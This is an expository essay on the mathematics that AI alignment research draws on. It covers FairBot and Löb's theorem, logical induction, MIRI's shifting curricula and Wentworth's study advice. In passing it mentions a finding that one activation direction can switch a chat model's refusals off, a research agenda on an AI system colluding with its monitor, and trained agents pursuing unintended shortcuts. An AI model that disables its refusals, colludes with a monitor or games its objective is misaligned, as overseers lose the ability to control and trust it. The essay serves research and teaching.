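# The mathematics used in AI alignment research, and how it has changed

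## Alignment research and the mathematics it draws on

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. This is difficult even in a simple video game. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to pick up a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. The agent learned to move right, and it still did so when the coin was somewhere else. The training scores could not have revealed the problem, because moving right and reaching the coin earn the same reward on every training level.

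*Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) notes that people first used "alignment" for the narrow problem of "pointing an AI in a direction", and only later for a whole field. Alignment is a large part of what much of the literature calls "AI safety", which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* defines as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects.

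### Agent foundations and empirical work

Agent foundations is theoretical work on what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. Its researchers mostly don't run experiments on trained models. A good example is "Robust cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", by Barász, Christiano and colleagues (2014). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the paper, the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

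Löb's theorem, a result in logic, can be used to show that two FairBots cooperate, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let φ stand for "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose the programs search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If a proof of φ exists, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ is true. Peano arithmetic is strong enough to prove this conditional: if φ is provable, then φ. By Löb's theorem, whenever Peano arithmetic proves such a conditional, it also proves φ. So φ is provable, and the two programs cooperate. The contribution consists entirely of this mathematical argument.

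Empirical alignment research trains, probes or tests actual AI models and reports measurements. One example is "Refusal in language models is mediated by a single direction" (Arditi and colleagues, 2024), a paper in interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations represent and do. While a language model processes text, it holds long lists of numbers called activations. In several publicly released chat models, the researchers found a single direction in the space of activations that predicts whether the model will refuse a request, based on how far the activations point along it. Adding or subtracting this direction switches refusal on or off. The result might not hold for models they didn't test.

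The split between agent foundations and empirical work is close to, but not the same as, the split between theory and experiment. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) call a work theoretical if its main conclusions rest on proofs, philosophical argument, reviews or untested frameworks, and applied if they rest on data. A proof about how neural networks learn is theoretical by that definition, though it has little to do with what an agent is. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that funds alignment research, treats the difference as one of degree and orders the disciplines in *Our priority research areas* roughly from most theoretical to most empirical.

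### Where the work appears

Conference papers are the easiest part of the field to find. The main machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and many authors also post their papers on arXiv, a public preprint server that doesn't require peer review. Other research appears as posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated website that opened in 2018, usually by one author or a small team. AI companies also publish documents such as system cards and risk reports, which describe a model's tests and risks.

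The mathematics differs between venues. Kirchner and colleagues gathered 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers and grouped them by the content of their titles and abstracts. Theoretical work tended to be on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Their data stop in 2022, but judging the field from a single venue is still misleading. The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counts safety papers at the three conferences and finds almost no agent foundations among them. It also cautions that preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety work.

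### The recurring fields

*Linear algebra* is the mathematics of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and of the matrices that transform them. After a language model processes "The keys on the table", its activations form a vector h. A researcher can look for a weighted sum of the entries of h that is high when the subject is plural. She can also look for a vector v that, when added to h, makes "are" more likely to come next than "is".

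*Optimisation* is the search for inputs that make a function as small as possible. In training a network, the inputs are the network's adjustable numbers, its weights w, and the function is its error L. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights against the slope of L by the rule w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the step size. With L(w) = w² and η = 0.1, a weight of 1 moves to 0.8, then to 0.64, and so on towards 0.

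Researchers use *probability* to calculate how likely data are when the underlying chances are known, and *statistics* to estimate those chances from data when they aren't. If a model answers 3 of 200 test prompts harmfully, the observed rate is 1.5%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%. *Information theory* measures how surprising an event is. If a model gave the event probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, so a word with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise and a word with probability 1/8 has three. The first stage of training a language model amounts to adjusting it so that human writing has lower surprise on average.

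*Causal inference* is the study of how intervening on one thing changes another, which correlation alone doesn't establish. Smoke is correlated with fire, for example, but producing smoke doesn't start a fire. Similarly, in interpretability, a direction in a network's activations may predict a behaviour even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers therefore replace part of the activations with values from a different input and see whether the behaviour changes, a test called activation patching.

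*Mathematical logic*, the field FairBot belongs to, studies what follows from which axioms. *Computability theory* studies which questions a program could settle given unlimited time. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. *Complexity theory* adds limits on time and memory. A large sudoku may take a long search to solve, but a finished one is quick to check. Alignment researchers care about that gap because people may soon have to supervise AI systems whose work they could not have done themselves. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda is largely about debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

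*Game theory* studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers use it to study whether honesty is a winning strategy in debate, and AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda also lists collusion between an AI system and its monitor.

*Learning theory* is the mathematical study of when a learner trained on some data will do well on new data. The coin-collecting agent shows why this matters for alignment, and AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda starts from the same worry, that a model can do well in training but act unsafely in a different setting. Classical results in the field are based on the number of parameters in a model, which is little help in predicting how well a neural network will do on new data. Levine points out that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions, including random labels.

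*Algebraic geometry* is the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. For example, if a model has two parameters, a and b, and its error is a²b², then the error is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The parameter values with zero error form two lines, and the point where they cross is called a singularity. Singular learning theory is a Bayesian learning theory that uses algebraic geometry to analyse models like this one, whose behaviour does not uniquely determine their parameters.

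*Category theory* studies how maps compose, regardless of what they map between. "Backprop as Functor" applies it to training, showing that when two networks are joined end to end, the training procedure for the whole is the composite of the procedures for the parts. Category theory's use for alignment is less settled than that of any other field on this list. In *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant recommended the paper but said they were not convinced by the safety case for such work.

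### Notation, tool and theorem

How much of a mathematical field a paper needs depends on the role the mathematics plays, so readers can infer little from the field's name alone. Mathematics can play more than one role in a single paper.

Mathematics serves as notation when a reader could replace the symbols with words without losing any of the argument. In the same forum discussion, a graduate student in mathematics read pieces on corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction) and on the ways a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The student found the ideas useful, but said "the math feels almost like an afterthought". Another participant disagreed and called the corrigibility writing "pre-formal", meaning that the concept still lacked definitions that would give a mathematician something to explore. Both could be right, since researchers often write down notation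 before they have a theorem.

Mathematics is a tool when researchers use results that other people proved to do calculations on data or models, as the refusal paper does with linear algebra. In the theorem role, the contribution is itself a proved statement, as with FairBot.

Related papers can use the same field of mathematics in different ways. Representation theory, for example, uses matrices to study groups, which are roughly systems of symmetries. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to multiply elements of finite groups and used representation theory to work out what the networks had learned. Marchetti and colleagues proved that for a certain class of networks, if the output is unchanged by the group's translations of the input, the weights must take a representation-theoretic form. A student could follow much of the experimental paper with a list of the relevant representations,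 but would need a strong command of the subject to check the proof.

The role that mathematics plays in a paper also matters when counting papers by field. Most papers that train a language model mention cross-entropy, a quantity from information theory, because it is the standard measure of error in training. A keyword search would count them all as information theory, though writing hardly any of them required a course in the subject.

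### Many matrices, little mathematics

The amount of notation on the page is a poor guide to difficulty. Elhage and colleagues studied how a network might store more features than it has dimensions, a feature being some property of the input, such as "the text is in French". Their small model squeezes a vector x of features through a matrix W and tries to rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It looks forbidding. Put five features into two dimensions, though, with b = 0 and the columns of W pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each entry of WᵀW is then the cosine of the angle between two corners: 1 for a corner with itself, 0.31 for neighbours, −0.81 for the rest. Switch on features 1 and 2, which are neighbours. The model reads each of them as 1 + 0.31 = 1.31. The other three come out at −0.5, −0.5 and −1.62, and ReLU sets them to zero. So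 the model recovers the right two features, somewhat too loud, and a first-year student who can multiply matrices has followed every step. (Proving which arrangements are best in general is much harder.)

An interpretability researcher with a degree in pure mathematics makes a similar point in *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*, describing a neural network as "just a stack of matrix multiplications". The researcher reports spending most of the working day on ideas for experiments, code and results, and says that some algebra has really helped "a handful of times".

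Readers need far more background to follow a comment of a few hundred words further down the same page, about schemes for training AI systems on human feedback. The writer models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Under this model, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The writer does not explain why, but the standard reason is that a debate has the form "there is an opening claim such that, for every rebuttal, there is a reply…", ending in a check that the judge can do quickly. Deciding statements of that alternating form is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Cross-examination, a variant of debate, extends the result to NEXP, the class of problems whose positive answers have proofs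 that a computer can check in exponential time.

Complexity theorists have proved that one prover facing a randomised verifier also reaches PSPACE (the theorem IP = PSPACE), which makes the second debater look redundant. But the equality fails relative to a typical oracle, meaning when the verifier can consult a black box. The writer is interested only in schemes that still work with a black box, and human judgement does look more like a black box than a formula whose structure a proof can use. Judging whether this reasoning is sound probably requires a graduate course in complexity theory.

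### The question in dispute

Which of these fields does alignment research use, has the mix changed, and should newcomers therefore learn different things? The graduate student had asked where to find the "coolest math" in AI safety. One reply recommended learning theory and causality. Another listed logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. The interpretability researcher recommended a job that "isn't exactly doing maths". Following all of this advice would take a newcomer years of study.

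No published census of alignment research by mathematical field appears to exist as of December 2026. The nearest studies use other categories. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh classify papers by risk and method. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, code conference papers by topic, method and type of evidence, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* sorts papers by topic. Levine's survey goes field by field, but he picked his examples to recruit mathematicians, so it is a better guide to what each field might offer than to how often researchers use it.

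The remaining evidence is indirect, since a paper's mathematics can only be guessed roughly from its topic. Interpretability, the largest safety topic in both conference counts, includes both the refusal paper, which uses first-year vector mathematics, and the work on finite groups. Both counts also classify papers by title and abstract alone, so they miss proofs in appendices.

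## The view that alignment is a problem in logic and the foundations of mathematics

For several years, staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held that alignment was mostly a mathematical problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in 2000, under a different name, to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what its staff then called the Friendly AI problem. According to MIRI's strategy update of January 2024, it focused on agent foundations from 2013 until a more engineering-heavy programme took over in 2017. The reading lists that recommended set theory and logic to newcomers date from this period.

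### Formalise the problem first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave the fullest statement of the case in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They start with an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a search algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm found a circuit that used the tracks on the board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features the designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein expect a smarter system to find stranger shortcuts, some of them catastrophic. They therefore think that even extensive testing is not enough without a formal understanding of why the system should keep behaving well.

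That understanding has two parts: an exact description of the problem that the system should solve, and an argument that the system solves it. Nobody can give the argument before the system exists, but people can work on the description now. MIRI's analogy is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player, which would draw the tree of all possible moves and replies and work backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too large to build. But without the idea of the tree, it would be hard to say what a practical chess program's shortcuts approximate, or to justify any confidence in them. MIRI wanted the equivalent of Shannon's tree for a machine that reasons about the real world.

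Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields the application came before the theory. They claim only that some theory has to come first where mistakes can cost lives. They also leave out useful subjects that others were already studying, such as program verification, the practice of proving that software meets its specification.

They thought the theory should be logic because of the particular problems they chose, which nobody could solve even in simplified settings.

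One problem was decision theory. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took another. Suppose the program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and therefore recommends defecting. But the two programs always make the same move, so both would do better if the program cooperated. A good theory would have to account for this logical link, and it is hard to say how far the link extends, for example when the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language or makes the same move only 98% of the time.

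Another was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who knows exactly how the machine works may still be unable to deduce where the ball will land. Ordinary probability theory cannot describe this person's uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners know everything that follows from their beliefs.

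Researchers who held this view also asked how an AI system could trust a more intelligent successor that it had designed. The system can't check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter than it is. So it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, and theorems by Gödel and Löb make this difficult when both systems reason by formal proof.

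A faster computer would not solve any of these problems. If they are real obstacles to building a safe system, logicians are better placed than programmers to remove them.

### What MIRI told newcomers to study

Louie Helm, who worked at MIRI, drew the practical conclusion in *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013). He had first taken Friendly AI for a programming problem, he wrote, but it was "mostly a math problem". He listed 22 university courses, which fall roughly into these fields:

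| Field | Courses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and foundations | Set theory, mathematical logic, incompleteness and undecidability, metamathematics, model theory, category theory | 6 |
| Probability and statistics | Combinatorics and discrete probability, Bayesian inference, probability theory | 3 |
| Theory of computation | Algorithms, computability and complexity, quantum computing | 3 |
| Programming | Functional programming, parallel computing, program verification | 3 |
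| AI | Machine learning, artificial intelligence | 2 |
| Psychology | Cognitive science, heuristics and biases | 2 |
| Other mathematics | Linear algebra, discrete mathematics, numerical analysis | 3 |

Which courses count as foundations is debatable. Computability theory grew out of logic, for example, so one could count seven. But on any reasonable count, courses in foundations far outnumber the single course in linear algebra. Helm called linear algebra indispensable for machine learning, and remarked, "It even shows up in analyses of things like neural networks." Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, appears only in a closing line of subjects to "also look into".

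He recommended the logic courses because he thought that a self-improving AI would have to get around Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and that metamathematics and model theory were the most likely places to learn how. He also recommended category theory, because it might let researchers import tools from other branches of mathematics.

A colleague wrote in the comments that most of the open problems were still philosophy, and that researchers would first have to turn them into mathematics, as Shannon had done for information. MIRI was therefore looking for great mathematicians rather than great programmers. The colleague expected the work to require "new fundamental math", but withdrew the word "fundamental" after a commenter replied that existing mathematics seemed powerful enough to express most problems. Another commenter pointed out that the list had no game theory, although an AI system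 would have to deal with other agents.

Nate Soares wrote a shorter list the following year, which became *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. He explained that Helm had chosen subjects that seemed useful or somewhat relevant, while he wanted only what people needed to follow MIRI's active research. He dropped quantum computing, parallel computing and numerical analysis. The basics ran from set theory through computability, logic and probability to statistics and machine learning. Soares recommended provability logic to readers interested in decision theory, and first-order logic to those interested in successors. He put linear algebra and category theory in "Other Tools", a section for subjects he considered helpful but unnecessary.

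The guide stayed online for years after MIRI's priorities had changed, with a 2015 curriculum still under the heading of MIRI's current research. In September 2016 MIRI added a notice that the guide covered its agent foundations agenda and that it now had a second agenda, focused on machine learning. In March 2019 it warned that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015, and it told people with a background in computer science to apply for engineering jobs, which required no prior knowledge of its research. In June 2022 it added that it was hiring less and referred readers with further questions to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a different organisation.

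### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is a good test of the claim that logic is useful for alignment, because it underlies both MIRI's best-known result about cooperation and its difficulty with successor agents.

Write □φ for the statement "Peano arithmetic proves φ". Gödel showed how to encode such statements as statements about whole numbers, so Peano arithmetic can reason about its own proofs. In this notation, Löb's theorem is:

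*If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.*

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove □φ → φ for every φ, even though this only means that its proofs are reliable. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. If Peano arithmetic proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the conditional is equivalent to saying that Peano arithmetic never proves 0 = 1, which means it is consistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

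The proof of Löb's theorem is short. It relies on a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". A standard result called the diagonal lemma guarantees that such a self-referring sentence exists. Assume that Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ. It then proves each of the following:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence that defines ψ.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), because Peano arithmetic knows that its proofs can use step 1 and can be chained together.
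3. □ψ → □□ψ, because it can verify any proof that exists.
4. □ψ → □φ, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □ψ → φ, from step 4 and the assumption.
6. ψ, because step 5 is exactly what ψ is equivalent to.
7. □ψ, because step 6 gives a proof of ψ and Peano arithmetic can verify it.
8. φ, from steps 5 and 7.

### Why two suspicious programs cooperate

Before MIRI's work, game theorists knew of a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when its opponent's code is identical to its own. This program is safe but fragile. Critch (2016) observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. Running the opponent's code to see what it does can also fail, because the opponent may be doing the same, and then neither program would ever finish.

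FairBot looks for a proof instead. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) prove that FairBot cooperates with itself, a result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. Their argument, written out in full, also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof of A, and FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B. Peano arithmetic can establish this from the code, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.
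2. It follows that if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" has a proof of each: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 3 and 2 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. Step 4 has the form □φ → φ, with φ standing for "A and B". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves A ∧ B.

So both programs cooperate, although neither is built to assume that the other will. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can exploit it.

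The two programs cooperate, even though mutual defection may seem equally consistent, because cooperating is the action that requires a proof. Suppose we reverse the rule and use the friendlier-sounding one, in which each program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", then show that both programs defect.

FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it would score higher by defecting. Barász and colleagues take this fault seriously, and their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

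PrudentBot checks the second condition in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra axiom for opponents such as FairBot, which defects against the constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that FairBot finds no such proof requires knowing that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods of this kind, and by Gödel's theorem Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself. If PrudentBot used the same system for both conditions, it could no longer cooperate with itself.

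The problem with successors also comes from Löb's theorem. To approve a successor on the grounds that whatever it proves is true, an AI system that reasons in Peano arithmetic must prove □φ → φ for every φ on which the successor might act. By the theorem, it can do this only for statements it can already prove, but the point of building a smarter successor is that it will prove things its designer hasn't. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Soares and Fallenstein had only partial solutions in 2014. Soares (2018) reported in *2018 Update* that he had solved the original version of a closely related problem, and said a paper would follow, though perhaps not soon.

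### Prices for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, is MIRI's main result on logical uncertainty. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement probability 0.3 one day, it must buy or sell that statement's shares at 30 cents that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps publishing new proofs.

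In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues require that, for such prices to be reasonable, no efficient trader can exploit them. An efficient trader is a trading strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit is called a logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be one.

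Suppose a tenth of the digits of π at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on are 7s, with no pattern that an efficient trader could spot. If the market kept charging 20 cents for each claim that the next such digit is a 7, a trader could sell a share in every claim and gain an average of 10 cents on each. The prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents, which matches the 10% probability a sensible person would give before calculating the digit.

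Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, so their shares might never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this framework the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and explains how it handles such statements. The framework values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the proofs published so far. One share in a statement and one in its negation are together worth $1 under every such assignment. If the pair cost 90 cents day after day, a trader could make 10 cents a day without risk. The sum of the two probabilities must therefore approach 1, even if the statement is undecidable.

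The guarantee applies only in the long run. A lemma in *Logical Induction* implies that a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. The criterion therefore places no limit on how wrong the prices can be over any finite period. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

### Garrabrant's advice

The 2019 notice on Soares's guide includes advice from Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction. People often asked him what mathematics to learn for agent foundations. He answered that he had found the introductory class in every subfield helpful and the later classes much less so. His other answer was to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. He considered the two answers very similar because these theorems appear throughout mathematics.

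A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged. If you draw a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, it must meet the diagonal, and at that point the output equals the input. Brouwer's theorem extends this to higher dimensions. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to set their prices. Each day they combine the traders into one trader whose orders depend continuously on the prices, and the theorem guarantees prices at which this trader can't make money. The sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem is also a fixed point, since it is equivalent to a claim about itself.

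These theorems matter so much to MIRI's problems because an agent that reasons about itself, or about others who are reasoning about it, needs beliefs that remain correct once everyone has taken them into account.

### Idealised agents and real networks

FairBot, as first defined, searches through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real program can do. Barász and colleagues note that a version that checks only proofs up to some length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. Critch then proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most n characters, and used it to show that agents with limited resources can cooperate robustly. These agents may still need an enormous amount of computation, but they don't have to search through infinitely many proofs.

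The objection that neural networks don't search for proofs is harder to answer. Training sets a language model's billions of weights, and nobody can derive from them a theorem about what the model will do. FairBot would almost certainly find no proof that such an opponent will cooperate, so it would defect. A related criticism of the chess analogy is that Shannon knew the rules before he described the ideal player, whereas MIRI had to guess what kind of system its theory would be about.

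Soares and Fallenstein anticipated part of this. They accepted that practical systems would reason with probabilities, but pointed out that many of the obstacles from Gödel's work reappear in early probabilistic logics. This is some evidence that the obstacles don't depend on formal proof, but it is fairly weak evidence about today's systems, since a probabilistic logic is much closer to Peano arithmetic than to a trained network.

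In 2018 Soares replied more generally that the critics had mistaken the purpose of the work, which was "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of wondering as a child how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, and he could think clearly about infinity at 20 only because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts. "ML researchers aren't running around using logical induction or functional decision theory", he wrote, and they weren't supposed to. In his view, logical induction mattered because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

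Both of MIRI's results do well by this standard. They make it much clearer what it would mean for a program to cooperate on the basis of a proof, or for a price to be a reasonable belief about an unproved theorem. But deconfusion is difficult to measure, and Soares admitted that the case for it rested mostly on abstract arguments and little on demonstrations. It is also unclear whether these were the confusions that made it hard to align the systems companies went on to build.

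That question came up again in the comments on MIRI's fundraising post of December 2025. A critic complained that Yudkowsky had once expected symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules, to reach general intelligence before deep learning, and that MIRI's conclusions hadn't changed when this proved wrong. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, answered that the choice of architecture had never been crucial to the argument. He wrote that alignment would be hard even for a machine people had built from parts they fully understood, and that deep learning makes it harder because developers grow such systems rather than craft them.

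Sabien may be right about the danger, but his reply does not defend the course list. The less designers decide how a system reasons, the less use they have for a theory of how it ought to reason. Logic would still be relevant if its theorems constrained every sufficiently good reasoner, including a trained network. MIRI's work makes this plausible for some theorems but does not establish it.

Researchers outside MIRI have made some use of the cooperation result. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) deals with agents whose policies depend on one another's, and derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem in an appendix.

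### MIRI changes direction

By the time Soares was defending deconfusion, MIRI had already begun to pursue it by other means. He wrote in 2018 that progress on agent foundations had depended on a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. The programme that MIRI began in 2017, alongside its continuing work on agent foundations, could also use good engineers. They would build software to test the researchers' intuitions, and look for a new basis for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent. Much of their code was in Haskell, a functional programming language, and they often thought about it in terms of type theory, an alternative to set theory as a foundation for mathematics.

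MIRI also stopped publishing most of its results. Soares feared that an insight into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to worry about this. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and to get useful criticism. Outsiders could also no longer judge from published results how well the new approach was working.

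In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was referring to the engineering work that followed the logical programme, though people sometimes read his remark as a verdict on the programme itself. MIRI assessed the whole field in its January 2024 update, and concluded that nobody, MIRI included, had made much progress relative to what was needed. The organisation would now put policy and communications ahead of research, and press governments for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

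The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained in that month's newsletter (2024) that AI had advanced quickly, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. Because this is a judgement about deadlines, someone who expects to have more time could accept everything MIRI said in 2014 and still study logic. Sabien, again giving only his own opinion, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

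MIRI has moved further from mathematics since then. Its *Research* page describes alignment research as a fairly small part of its activities. In December 2025 it projected median spending of about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of its governance work. It isn't short of money. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser and a separate gift of $10 million. MIRI's June 2026 newsletter again calls for a global halt and introduces AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. MIRI still writes reading lists for newcomers. In September 2026 its governance researchers published some on the *MIRI TGT Blog* for people who want to do technical research on AI governance.

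## The view that a theory of agents needs tools from many fields

Logical induction was already a step away from pure logic, because it dealt with the prices a reasoner should pay for bets rather than with what it can prove. Other researchers went further, keeping MIRI's questions about agents but looking for answers in probability, information theory, causality and learning theory. Shallow Review's *Theory* pages list only four papers on "tiling agents", the problem of AI systems that modify themselves into something unsafe. They list ten on natural abstractions, a theory of concepts built on probability, and six on the learning-theoretic agenda. Seven more belong to a programme whose researchers hope to use category theory to infer an AI system's goals regardless of its hardware. These counts are only a rough guide, because the reviewers decided what to include.

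John Wentworth has made the fullest case for learning a little of many fields. Vanessa Kosoy has instead built a research programme on one field, learning theory.

### Wentworth's Study Guide

Wentworth wrote his *Study Guide* in 2021 for students who want to work on "technical problems we don't understand", including alignment. He argues that if the field's own tools were good enough, someone would already understand the problem. So the missing tools probably have to come from other fields, and it is hard to know in advance which ones.

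Wentworth draws four principles from this. The first is breadth over depth, because a first course teaches a subject's main questions and what its tools are for, and later courses add less. Garrabrant gave similar advice about introductory classes. Second, students should practise generalising, for example by keeping a list of 10 to 20 hard problems and trying each new tool on one of them. Third, they should be able to model anything, and if they can't see how to model some system even in principle, they should study a field that shows how. Fourth, they should study a lot, auditing courses and often skipping prerequisites. Wentworth adds that this isn't for people who already struggle with a normal course load, and that nobody needs to cover the whole list of subjects.

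His strongest unusual recommendation is convex optimisation, the study of minimising bowl-shaped functions, on which walking downhill always leads to the lowest point. He expects it to become a standard university course, as linear algebra did in the United States only in the 1950s and 60s. He calls causal models the main "language" for turning intuitions about the world into probabilistic models, and values information theory for doing the same with intuitions about agents. He considers control theory, which covers problems like how to stop a thermostat from making a room alternately too hot and too cold, useful at a basic level. He regrets not having taken statistical mechanics as an undergraduate.

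Economics has a larger place here than it had in MIRI's lists. Wentworth thinks a successful theory of agency will very likely involve something like markets. One of his exercises is to calculate how *N* economists, each with a basket of goods and different tastes, would end up trading. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a critic's retelling, has him complaining that alignment researchers don't understand "the most basic theory of agents". Wentworth said the dialogue did not importantly misrepresent him.

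He plays down much of a pure mathematics degree. Students need to be able to write proofs, but he recommends learning this outside the core courses in analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus. When a commenter proposed analysis, abstract algebra and topology as fundamentals, he replied that these were exactly the prerequisites he would skip. He considers the core concepts of logic important but sees little value in proving everything carefully. The guide's main reading on self-reference is *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book. He warns against fields that are promoted as very general but are rarely useful, and he thinks a lot of advanced mathematics is like this.

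The guide largely reflects Wentworth's own path as a researcher, as he says himself. He supports the case for breadth by tracing his main ideas about agency to many sources. His best-known theory is a better test of the need for breadth, since other people can check which mathematics it needs.

### Natural latents

An AI system might predict the world as well as people do while using quite different concepts. An instruction phrased in human concepts might then have no clear translation into the system's concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can guarantee that its concepts are contained in another agent's.

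They treat a concept as a latent variable, or latent: something an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation:* once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so neither gives any further information about the other.
- *Redundancy:* X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

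The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to find the temperature, and once the temperature is known, observing the molecules in one chunk gives almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

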